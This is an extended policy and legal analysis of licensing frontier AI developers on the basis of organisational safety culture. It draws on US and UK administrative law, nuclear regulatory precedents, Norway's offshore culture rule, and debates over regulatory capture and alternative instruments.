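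An official who wants a particular result has the same freedom. He can count incident reports against a company that criticizes him and in favor of one that flatters him, and give plausible reasons for both decisions. He may not even have to refuse a license, since a company that needs his approval will hesitate to testify against his agency. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a former head of New York's financial regulator, who had allegedly told an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held only that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Frontier developers regularly lobby about the rules that bind them, which would make them obvious targets for this kind of pressure.

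Favoritism is harder to catch, because a company with an undeserved license has no reason to sue. A regulator's formal independence offers limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, and Hanson said he was given no cause.

### Fair notice

American courts would deal with the first complaint under the vagueness doctrine, part of the constitutional guarantee of due process. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a protest outside an Illinois high school, and a court fined him $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The justices explained that a vague law can punish people who had no warning, and that it leaves police, judges and juries to make policy case by case. A vague law that touches on speech also makes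 people avoid lawful conduct for fear of breaking it.

The justices still upheld the noise ordinance, although they called the question close. It punished only willful acts that disrupted a school or were about to, and anyone can check whether classes have stopped. The justices contrasted it with an ordinance they had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the sidewalk for "annoying" passersby. A license condition that required only "good safety culture" would be vague in a similar way. A license could instead require someone on shift who can stop a model without asking permission, and an inspector could check that, as with the school rule.

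U.S. courts protect businesses from vague laws less than they protect protesters. In *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a village ordinance that required a $150 license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop sued before the village had enforced the rule. The justices upheld it, partly because companies can be expected to read the rules that govern them and can ask officials what they mean. The village had a procedure for asking, which the shop had not used. To defeat the whole ordinance, the shop would have had to show that it was vague in every application. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* traces the present framework to this case. Under that framework, courts review criminal laws and threats to constitutional rights strictly and economic regulation more loosely.

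A bare culture condition might survive an early challenge to its wording, because some conduct, such as telling staff to delete bad test results, would plainly break it. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned a criminal statute, the Supreme Court weakened the rule that one clear case can save a vaguely worded law. In 2018 Justice Gorsuch argued that severe civil penalties, such as the loss of a professional license, deserve strict review too. If Congress backed a culture condition with prison terms, the stricter test would certainly apply.

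The more likely problem is a penalty for conduct that officials had seemed to accept. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that Fox and ABC broadcasts were indecent because of a few swear words and a brief shot of nudity. The broadcasters had lacked fair notice, because the agency's guidance when the programs aired had not made clear that such fleeting material could break the rule. The ruling also set aside fines of about $1.24 million on ABC stations. Fox had paid no fine, but the Court thought the possible use of the finding in a later case and the damage to Fox's reputation were serious enough to set aside that finding too.

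A published conduct rating could do similar damage. If a licensing body had for years accepted a company's use of disappearing messages for safety discussions and then changed its mind, it could not fairly lower the company's rating for messages sent before the change. It should publish the new view and apply it from then on.

### Reasons, delegated power and fines

An agency can apply even a clearly worded rule badly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, and required agencies to examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to their decisions. Courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones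 later.

Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the doctrine most likely to defeat a license refusal based on safety culture. The agency would lose if it ignored the company's evidence, or treated two similar companies differently without explaining why. It may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, as the Supreme Court held in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009). A judge could find that the explanation was missing without taking a view on the company's culture.

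The agency may also lack the legal power to judge culture. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress authorized an agency only to ensure that "models are safe", a court might conclude that this doesn't cover the way a company's managers treat its staff. The Court also expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, such as licensing an industry. But the Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term or exercise judgment within limits. The statute should therefore name leadership, staffing and internal challenge as grounds for a license, and authorize the agency to set standards for them.

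Congress can't give an agency the power to refuse licenses without any guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, because Congress had set its general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. A statute that named the hazards, the organizational grounds and the purpose of the license would probably survive a similar challenge. One that allowed refusal whenever officials thought it "in the public interest" might survive too, since the Court has accepted similar words before, but it would give the three dissenters a stronger argument and leave a biased official more discretion.

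The Securities and Exchange Commission used its own in-house judge to fine defendants $300,000 for fraud, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury. The ruling shouldn't apply to refusing a license or holding back a model, because neither is a money penalty. It would matter for penalties for deception, which fines suit best, because lying to an inspector resembles fraud. The licensing body could avoid the problem by asking a federal court to impose its larger fines. That would be slower, but fines are rarely urgent.

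### When the license covers speech

The law is much stricter when someone needs official permission to speak. In 1963 the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse permits for reasons including "decency", "good order" and "morals". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that such a permit law needs narrow, objective and definite standards. *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988) applied this principle to a mayor's power over newspaper boxes on sidewalks. The newspaper could challenge the law without first applying for a permit, because the mayor's unlimited discretion might lead publishers to censor themselves.

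The Court added in *Lakewood* that ordinary licensing laws, such as building permit requirements, seldom raise this danger even when the builder is a newspaper. A license to run large and hazardous computing operations looks more like a building permit than a parade permit. But some of what a developer does is closer to speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license, because the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In 2001 another federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but allowed the government more room to regulate what the code does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's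 death, was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Publishing a model for anyone to download most resembles Bernstein's case. Private training and internal use resemble it less, although a developer could argue that choosing what its model will say is an editorial decision. If courts agreed, the earlier answers would change.

| Doctrine | Effect on a culture condition if the licensed activity counts as speech |
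|---|---|
| Vagueness | Strict review; published guides might not rescue a vague condition |
| Reasoned decisions | Judges would look harder at the evidence and at possible hostility to the company's views |
| Delegation | Congress would have to write narrow standards into the statute itself |
| Jury trial | Little change, but the company could add a free speech defense |
| Permits for speech | The company could sue before applying, and the licensing body would need short deadlines |

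The licensing body can reduce this risk by not judging an organization on the content of lawful outputs. After Grok's antisemitic posts, for example, an inspector could properly have asked why the faulty update stayed active so long, but she could not safely have marked down xAI's culture because the posts were offensive. She should also ignore an executive's speech against regulation, although a false statement to her about a test would count.

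### Character at two nuclear plants

Critics of a culture criterion also have to account for American law, which already allows a regulator to judge an organization. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC ask about an applicant's character as well as its technical and financial qualifications. In NRC (1993), an agency licensing board held that a plant's license may be transferred only to a company with the character and competence to give adequate assurance that it will manage the plant safely.

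The NRC faced this problem at the South Texas Project, two reactors that Houston Lighting & Power was building. Investigators had found that construction staff intimidated the people who inspected their work. In September 1980 the Commission ordered a licensing board to hold an early hearing on the company's managerial competence and character. The NRC staff then filed a memorandum on what standards to use, so the company was learning the standards while it was being judged.

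The hearing ran in phases. In March 1984 the board found no basis "at this time" for concluding that the company lacked competence or character, according to the NRC's appeal board. It still had to hear evidence on a study of the engineering done by Brown & Root, the company's contractor. The company had commissioned the study from a consultant, and a question remained about whether it should have told the regulator sooner. The board resolved that phase in June 1986. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1986), the appeal board summarized the final outcome as a finding that the applicants had adequate managerial character and competence. The NRC cited the board's decisions as a basis for the first reactor's operating license.

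The fullest account of the test comes from Three Mile Island. The accident in March 1979 destroyed Unit 2, but the NRC also ordered Unit 1, which was shut for refueling, to stay closed. The case that followed took more than 155 days of hearings with 13 parties. During the case, the NRC learned that operators had cheated on their license examinations. Metropolitan Edison, the former operating company, was convicted in 1984 in a case about falsified leak tests at Unit 2, after pleading guilty to one count and no contest to six.

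In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the Commission admitted that character was harder to define than competence. It asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the company had enough character to run the plant safely and within the rules. It counted only conduct that had a rational connection to safe operation and bore on candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow requirements, or acceptance of responsibility for public safety. It would generally look at a pattern of behavior and what the company had done to correct it, rather than at a single act.

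The Commission applied this test and allowed Unit 1 to restart. A new company, GPU Nuclear, now ran the plant, although it had the same parent as the previous operator. Of its 435 managers, professionals and licensed operators at the plant, 235 had joined since the accident, and the training staff had grown from seven to 55. The company had added three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff, and the Commission made keeping them a condition. As another condition, the Commission barred most of Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from responsible posts at Unit 1 without Commission approval. It found no persuasive evidence that anyone now in charge had personally done wrong.

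Commissioner James Asselstine disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he accused his colleagues of accepting "Band-Aid, short-term fixes" without dealing with the root causes of the company's character problems. Chairman Nunzio Palladino replied that the company had corrected its 1979 management faults and was now a different and better organization. The dispute was over whether replacing an organization's people is enough to fix it. The cheating and one proven case of retaliation both came after the accident, which supports Asselstine's view, but by 1985 the company had changed its leaders again.

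These cases are better precedents for judging conduct than culture, because false records, cheating and retaliation leave evidence that a hearing can test, and shared attitudes mostly don't. Both companies also won, so neither case shows that a refusal would survive in court. Regulators have refused licenses, though less often. In 1964 the NRC's predecessor refused to renew the license of Hamlin Testing Laboratories, a small radiography firm, over its record of violations and false statements, and an appeals court upheld the decision. In January 1984 a licensing board refused a license for the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the owner's quality checks. The agency's appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant got its license later that year.

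### Why the NRC did not make culture a rule

The NRC addressed culture directly in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which sets out what the Commission expects of licensees but is not enforceable, so it cannot support refusing a license. The agency drafted it after several failures that it traced partly to culture, including guards who slept on shift at a nuclear plant. Of the 76 public comments on the drafts, some asked how the NRC would enforce the policy, and one complained that a policy statement could not set broad performance standards. The Commission answered that it could still write a rule, but that a policy statement was, for now, a more effective way to engage the people it regulated.

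The policy covered hospital clinics and industrial radiographers as well as power companies. The Commission cited this diversity as its reason for leaving implementation out of the statement. A binding standard would have had to suit all these groups.

The NRC also separated what an organization does from what its people value. It can monitor performance to decide whether a company has complied, and poor performance may point to a weak culture. But the NRC wrote in its statement that it "will not monitor or trend values," which it leaves to the organization. This largely avoids the vagueness objection, since a company can't lose its license for having the wrong attitudes.

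Critics also thought the agency had avoided its job. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, mocked the Commission for declaring positive cultures "swell" while taking no steps to require them. He has a point about the gap between how important the NRC says culture is and what it requires. A body that licensed about five AI developers would also have less reason to avoid a rule on the grounds that its licensees vary too much. But developers would still need fair notice of what the rule requires, and binding conditions on conduct would provide that better than a binding condition on values.

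### Broad discretion in Britain

British law instead leaves the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) broad discretion over license conditions. A licensee can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether ONR's decision was lawful, rational and fair but doesn't replace ONR's view with the court's own.

The first limit is the purpose of the statute. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister who had refused to act on milk producers' complaints must use his discretion to promote the aims of the Act that granted it. ONR has the power to set conditions "in the interests of safety", so using it to punish a licensee for criticizing ONR would be unlawful, though the licensee would have to prove the motive.

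Public bodies in Britain have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but fairness often requires them to when the stakes are high. The House of Lords held in 1993 that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms. A company about to lose its business would also have a strong claim to be given reasons. A public body must also follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, as the Supreme Court held in a 2015 immigration case, *Mandalia v Home Secretary*. In 2018 the Court added that unequal treatment alone does not make a decision unlawful, so a company treated differently from others has to show that the difference was irrational or unfair in some other recognized way.

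Irrationality is a high bar. The leading case, *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), also concerned a license. A town let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15, and the court upheld the condition because it was not so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

Judicial review is also limited as a remedy. The company must apply promptly, and within three months at most, and a judge who finds a fault normally sends the decision back to the regulator. British law gives a general right to appeal to a minister over safety licenses, but expressly excludes nuclear site licenses. A licensee can appeal to an employment tribunal against some enforcement notices from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A company that must deal with ONR for decades also has good reasons not to sue it.

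Guides therefore provide much of the control over ONR's discretion, and they are changing. 39 Essex Chambers expects that the government's push for more proportionate regulation may lead ONR to accept some risks that would now stop an application. ONR could lawfully refuse one company this year and accept a similar one later, but it would need to point to the change in policy.

For an AI license, the British model would give officials useful flexibility, but it relies on a long-established regulator whose practices companies already know. A new regulator working under ministers who also buy AI models should have less discretion, and its decisions should be open to fuller appeal.

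### A fair procedure

The first safeguard belongs in the statute, because it binds the licensing body and not the company:

> Illustration 12. The licensing body shall not refuse, restrict or revoke a license because of a company's safety culture unless it identifies a condition the company has broken or a required demonstration the company has failed. It shall disregard any opinion on public policy that the company or its staff have expressed.

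Officials could still ask about culture and use the answers to decide where to inspect, explain why a breach happened and choose a remedy, but they could not treat a poor culture as a breach in itself.

The licensing body should also publish its guides before it applies them, with examples of arrangements it would accept and reject. It should answer companies' written questions within a set time and publish the answers, with confidential details removed, so that competitors get the same advice. American courts have struck down "guidance" that an agency treated as binding without first asking for public comment. If the body wants a fixed pass mark, it should adopt it as a rule after consultation.

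Inspectors should record what they saw and when, keep any evidence that favors the company, and give the company the substance of the case against it. They can protect a frightened witness by giving the company only a summary of her account, but then the account should not be the only proof.

The licensing body should give a company notice and time to correct a fault before acting against its license. Federal law already requires this before an agency withdraws a license, except for willful violations or where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The Three Mile Island order relied on that exception, and the Commission accepted that it had to lift the immediate shutdown once it had resolved the concerns that led to the order. A dangerous model may justify the same urgency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a racehorse trainer whose horse had been drugged, the Supreme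 Court allowed a state to suspend a license before a hearing but required a prompt hearing afterward. An AI licensing body could impose a hold immediately and hear the company within ten working days.

The inspector who built the case should not decide it. The Constitution doesn't always require this, since the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate and judge the same doctor in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Federal law usually separates the two jobs, but it exempts first-time license applications. Still, an inspector who has spent six months on a company is likely to believe her own findings. At Three Mile Island, the NRC staff had to argue their position before the licensing board like the other parties. An AI regulator could leave the decision to a panel of three members with fixed terms, who see only the file that the company sees.

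An appeal should go to a separate tribunal that can re-examine the facts, and then to a court on questions of law. The tribunal should finish within about 60 days and hear evidence only on disputed facts, because an AI developer can't wait nearly six years as the operator of Three Mile Island did.

Someone besides the company must be able to appeal when the body grants a license, so that favoritism can be caught. NRC boards have let people who live near a plant take part in its licensing. The 1993 decision accepted a petitioner who spent seven days a month within 35 miles. An AI model has no comparable neighbors, so the statute could name who may appeal, such as employees in safety roles and the company's independent evaluators.

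### One refusal, written twice

Tarnbeck, an invented developer, holds a provisional license and applies to use its new model across the company. The licensing body replies:

> We refuse the application. Tarnbeck's safety culture is weak. Morale is low and several researchers have left. The chief executive has called our conditions "theater". We are not satisfied that the company's leaders put safety first.

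Tarnbeck would probably win its appeal even if every sentence in this letter is true. The letter names no condition and no failed demonstration, and it doesn't explain how low morale or the departures affected control of the model. It treats the chief executive's opinion of the regulator as evidence, which invites a claim of retaliation. Tarnbeck can't tell what to fix, and a friendlier company with the same turnover might have received its license.

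Now suppose the body follows the procedure. Its published rule requires a company at this stage to escalate at least 80 percent of planted faults within an hour. Tarnbeck's staff escalate four of the first ten. The body sends the results, gives the company 90 days to improve, and plants ten more. This time the staff escalate five. Tarnbeck objects that two of the faults they missed fell during maintenance it had announced. The panel writes:

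> We refuse the application because Tarnbeck failed the escalation test twice. We accept that one missed fault fell during announced maintenance and exclude it, which leaves five of nine. We count the other, which came 40 minutes after the maintenance ended. According to the logs, the analyst on duty waited for a product manager's approval before raising the alarm on three nights. This also breaks the condition that someone on duty can stop a model without asking permission. Two other developers passed the same test. We gave no weight to staff morale or to the chief executive's remarks. Tarnbeck may apply again once it has removed the approval step, and we will then run a new test. It may appeal within 30 days.

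Tarnbeck could still challenge the second letter by arguing that ten faults are too few, and the panel should know how often the test is wrong. If each fault is an independent trial, a sound company that escalates 90 percent of faults would miss the pass mark on one test about 7 percent of the time, and on two in a row about 0.5 percent of the time. The second chance also helps weak companies. One that escalates half its faults would pass a single test about 5 percent of the time, and at least one of two about 11 percent of the time. The body can accept that error more easily at this stage, since a company that passes by luck still faces further checks before it may release the model.

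Tarnbeck could also argue that the test measures its monitoring and not its culture. The panel could agree and still refuse, because its stated reason was the failed test and the broken condition. The product manager's role suggests that commercial staff had authority over safety decisions, so the body would look for the same problem in release decisions.

If Tarnbeck had escalated nine of ten faults and met its other conditions, the body would have had to grant the application even if half the safety staff had said in confidence that they were afraid to object. The body could have added inspections and looked for suppressed objections, but it could not have refused the application unless it found a breach.

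## Who gains and loses, and what could be done instead

After the second letter, Tarnbeck's managers would know what the licensing body tests. They could give the night shift a list of likely planted faults and a script for raising the alarm, and the company might then pass the test without anyone becoming more willing to interrupt a launch. Even a lawful license can have effects like this, and it might also shut out small rivals or require judgments that no public body has the staff to make.

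### Performing for the inspector

Staff can rehearse interviews and surveys more easily than a response to a planted fault. Rehearsing may also do harm by teaching them that safety is something one says to officials. In their 2013 chapter "Why regulators should stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead", Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt argue that officials should leave a company's norms and assumptions alone and work on its safety management systems, which inspectors can see and managers can change. They warn that a culture requirement could even make a company less safe, because as people try to understand the concept of safety culture, "attention is pulled away from addressing more manifest safety issues" (quoted in Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, 2015).

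Since the early 2000s, Norway has legally required its offshore oil companies to promote a sound "health, safety and environment culture". The regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, let each company decide what "sound" meant. For *Regulating the Intangible*, Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov (2017) interviewed eight people at the regulator and 13 who knew the culture programs of three oil companies.

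The early results support the skeptics. Officials wanted companies to examine how they were managed, but consultants sold the companies surveys, and the companies introduced individual safety contracts and T-shirts reading "I am responsible for safety here". One official called the requirement "food for the consultants". The rule originally said that "everyone" in the industry should take on responsibility, but the regulator later removed the word to discourage programs aimed at individual workers.

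Enforcement went badly too. Some accident reports blamed poor culture. Officials told Bye and colleagues that newspapers seized on this, one company's share price fell, and trade unions took it as an insult to their members. The regulator then became very reluctant to use the term. Its reasoning had also been nearly circular, because investigators treated a company's many rule violations as evidence of a poor culture and then used the poor culture to explain the violations.

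Antonsen and colleagues nevertheless think the rule did some good. It gave inspectors a legal basis for asking top managers what information they used to judge how safe the company was, and managers fell back on monthly accident statistics. One engineer at the regulator, who had taken years to see the point of the rule, now defended it strongly but hoped that nobody would ever base a decision on it.

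This evidence is limited. None of the 21 interviewees did front-line work, several were judging a policy they had helped carry out, and the study did not measure accidents. Some company staff said they would have run culture programs anyway. The interviews are good evidence that the rule changed what officials asked, but they can't show that the platforms became safer. Grote and Weichbrodt's chapter also offers an argument rather than measurements.

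Relying on rules has its own risks. *Trapped by compliance?* (2017), a study of the Norwegian regulator's investigation reports, started from the concern that emphasizing enforcement makes companies focus on whether individual workers obey the rules. *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?* (Nævestad, Storesund Hesjevoll and Elvik, 2021) reviewed several industries and identified six relationships between regulators and safety culture, so regulators have more options than enforcing culture or ignoring it.

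The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the Norwegian regulator never issued an order based on the culture rule. Illustration 12 would limit an AI licensing body in the same way. But companies would still want a good conduct rating, and would put on a show to get one. The licensing body should keep survey scores out of the rating, change the planted faults often, and rely most on records that staff make for their own work, such as chip schedules and alert logs. Faking those records would be fraud, which is riskier than coaching someone for an interview.

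### Fixed costs and small companies

Part of the cost of a license is the same for every company. For example, the 5.6 people needed to staff each monitoring desk around the clock would cost about $2.2 million a year at an assumed $400,000 each, whether the company has 20 employees or 3,000. Suppose the fixed costs of a full license total $50 million a year.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as a share of revenue |
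|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its August 2026 rate | $40 billion | 0.1% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold | $5 billion | 1% |
| At the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework | $500 million | 10% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 250% |

Thresholds exempt small companies, which is the usual reply to the charge that licensing protects incumbents. The exemption does remove the last row of the table, but a company that reached the $500 million threshold would face the whole $50 million at once, and might prefer to stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival. The licensing body could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties.

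Thresholds based on computing power have another weakness. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of companies that may be unable to comply. If computing prices fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $2.4 million after four years and would still need a license. Legislators would have to raise the threshold regularly or base it on spending.

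Critics have good historical examples of licensing that protected existing businesses. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline in 40 years. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that broadcast licenses were meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but came to protect the businesses that held them.

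Both agencies did something an AI licensing body need not do. The aviation board asked whether the public needed another airline, which invited existing airlines to argue that it didn't. Radio frequencies are scarce, so one station's license keeps another off the air. A statute could rule out both problems:

> Illustration 13. The licensing body shall not limit the number of licenses or consider whether a new licensee would take business from existing ones.

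This would stop the most direct form of protection. Existing companies could still lobby for expensive conditions that they already met.

### The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic

Critics made that accusation repeatedly in the fall of 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace of development and Altman agreed. In a post on September 13, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, Sacks told them to slow down on their own if their models scared them. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting outside evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. Townhall also argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more.

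Some critics are hard to dismiss as hostile to the companies. Joe Lonsdale, who says he is proud to be an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules it favors could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, accepts that many safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but fears a "safety cartel", as he told Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In the same article, Kristy Loke of King's College London calls the timing suspicious, because cheaper Chinese models are undercutting American ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

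A company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so the motives of Amodei and Altman don't settle whether a license is a good idea. But those motives are a good reason to keep both men from writing the license's conditions.

The fixed-cost argument also fits the case badly. Townhall names Meta as the rival most exposed to new rules, but also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year while OpenAI is heading for a loss of about $14 billion. Meta could pay for a $50 million license more easily than OpenAI. Restrictions on models that anyone can download, which a developer can't withdraw, would hurt Meta more. A condition like Illustration 10, which requires a developer to be able to return customers to an earlier model, could amount to a ban on publishing covered models if officials read it strictly.

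The more serious threat to competition is that a license condition written for other purposes could prevent developers from publishing their models. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed American ones by a little over four months. A licensing body should therefore decide openly whether a developer may publish a covered model, based on evidence of the harm the model could do.

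The communications agency Wheeler led once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects people to modify free AI models just as easily without a license, and no license condition would solve this problem. Assessing Meta's managers, for example, would not stop someone in another country from removing the safeguards from a model Meta has already published.

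### Finding people who can judge

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents quoted in *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), says regulators must be able to "match the best minds in industry". In the law review essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues similarly asked whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically possible and whether a government could run them. They warned against adopting any of the four before answering both questions.

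A licensing body would recruit from a small field. Its main association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has twelve member organizations, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). In September more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, Johnson reports. If half of them were experienced evaluators, a licensing body that hired 15 would take about a seventh of that half. The field also includes people who did not sign, but the private assessors that California plans to credential would be hiring from it too.

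Money need not be the obstacle to hiring inspectors. Forty-five inspectors could assess the five frontier developers in a year, and paying them $600,000 each would cost $27 million, about six hours of OpenAI's revenue at its August rate. Ordinary government pay scales stop far below $600,000, so the legislature would have to exempt the agency from them. The legislature would also have to make recruits from AI companies sell their shares, which some would refuse to do.

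Licensing an organization takes fewer of the scarce machine learning and security experts than approving models does. An inspector doesn't have to understand a model's architecture to find that a monitoring post is empty or that nobody answered an objection. Former nuclear, aviation and bank examiners could do much of this work, with specialists to judge the quality of evaluations. A team of 45 might need only 15 machine learning and security experts. But the Norwegian engineers took years to become comfortable with questions about management, so management specialists may need as long to become comfortable with AI.

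Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, would be harder to prevent. Evaluators now work under contracts with the developers they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind California's new auditing laws, told Johnson that this can create a conflict of interest. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

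Even evaluators who refuse developers' money belong to a small, closely connected group. Bak-Coleman finds the same people on several organizations' boards and traces much of the field's growth to donors in the effective altruism movement, which funds work on catastrophic risks. For example, a former METR executive who now sits on METR's board was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has engaged both groups. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for such ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also objects to family and funding links between METR's donors and Anthropic's founders. These links are a reason to require disclosure, but critics have not shown that the links changed any of METR's findings.

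Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants every day. But resident inspectors are government employees, so a plant manager who dislikes one can't decline to renew a contract. A licensing body could employ its own resident inspectors. It should collect its budget through a levy on all developers, because an agency that relied on license fees from five companies would lose about a fifth of them whenever it revoked a license.

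Regulators staffed by public employees aren't necessarily strong either. *Permitted to be powerful?* (2018) compares Norway's petroleum and maritime regulators and finds that they differ in power even though they have the same formal authority over safety.

Outsiders may also mistakenly conclude that a regulator has been captured. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug approval, showed in a 2004 model that larger and older companies can do better than smaller, newer ones even when the regulator is not captured. An AI licensing body might decide OpenAI's fifth application faster than a newcomer's first simply because it already knew the company. To catch real favoritism, an auditor would have to compare what the body accepted as proof from each company, which is one more reason to publish its decisions.

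### Four alternatives

Governments could use other instruments, alone or together.

| Instrument | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of models | What one model can do, and how well its safeguards work, when tested | Danger before the test; changes in the company afterward |
| Licensed private assessors | Whatever the law or their contract lets them examine | What the developer withholds; problems an assessor fears to report |
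| Liability and insurance | Harm that a victim can prove in court | Harm too large for the company to pay for; near misses |
| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | What the company publishes and what staff dare to report | Problems nobody writes down or reports |

Model approval is the most direct check on dangerous capabilities, and an organizational license can't replace it, because a well-run company can still build a model that nobody should release. However, Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the drug approval process would work poorly for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, some of the harms are unknown, and many different actors share responsibility for a model.

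Private assessors can grow faster than a public agency and pay market salaries. In Ball's plan, several authorized bodies would compete, partly on cost and on how they check compliance. Competition could produce better methods, but with five frontier developers, an assessor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its possible market. Ball includes safeguards against assessors lowering their standards to win clients. Government could also inspect the assessors' work, which *Beyond Compliance Monitoring* calls "auditing the auditors".

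As Sacks and Townhall argue, liability doesn't require an official to predict anything, and it costs a harmless start-up very little. It fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would save the public $2.5 billion a year in expected harm but save the company only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

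Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, and insurers can judge organizations. The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants has used ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, to help set premiums. But AI insurers have no comparable ratings and few past claims on which to base premiums.

Disclosure is inexpensive, and several states already require it. Whistleblower protection makes it more reliable, but both measures fail when staff are too afraid to speak up.

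### What organizational assessment adds

The developer that wanted to move 40 of its 120 safety staff shows how licensing differs from the alternatives. An authority that approves models would not notice the move, because no model has changed. An assessor might notice if its contract covered staffing, but couldn't stop it. A court would become involved only after someone had suffered harm, and the public would learn of the move only if an employee risked telling them. Under Illustration 2, the licensing body would see the plan beforehand and could refuse it.

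Hopkins's account of BP shows the same gap in another industry. According to *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, BP's safety experts had little power before the Deepwater Horizon disaster and answered to commercial managers, who tended to put production first. Afterward, the company gave them a strong voice in the boardroom. A regulator would not have learned who the experts reported to by approving the drilling equipment, but an inspector could have found out from an organization chart and a few interviews. It is less certain that BP would have changed its structure at a regulator's request, without a disaster.

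Assessing the organization adds evidence about staffing, authority and dissent while there is still time to act, even at a company with no model awaiting approval. It adds little when the danger lies in the model itself or comes from misuse by people outside the company.

Most of this does not require a license. A statute could place the duties in Illustrations 1 to 7 directly on every developer above a threshold, give inspectors access to its records and staff, and let the agency hold back a model if the developer violated those duties. Wheeler favors something similar, with enforceable standards and a specialized agency but no licenses. Such a statute would cost established developers about as much as a license would, but newcomers could start without asking permission.

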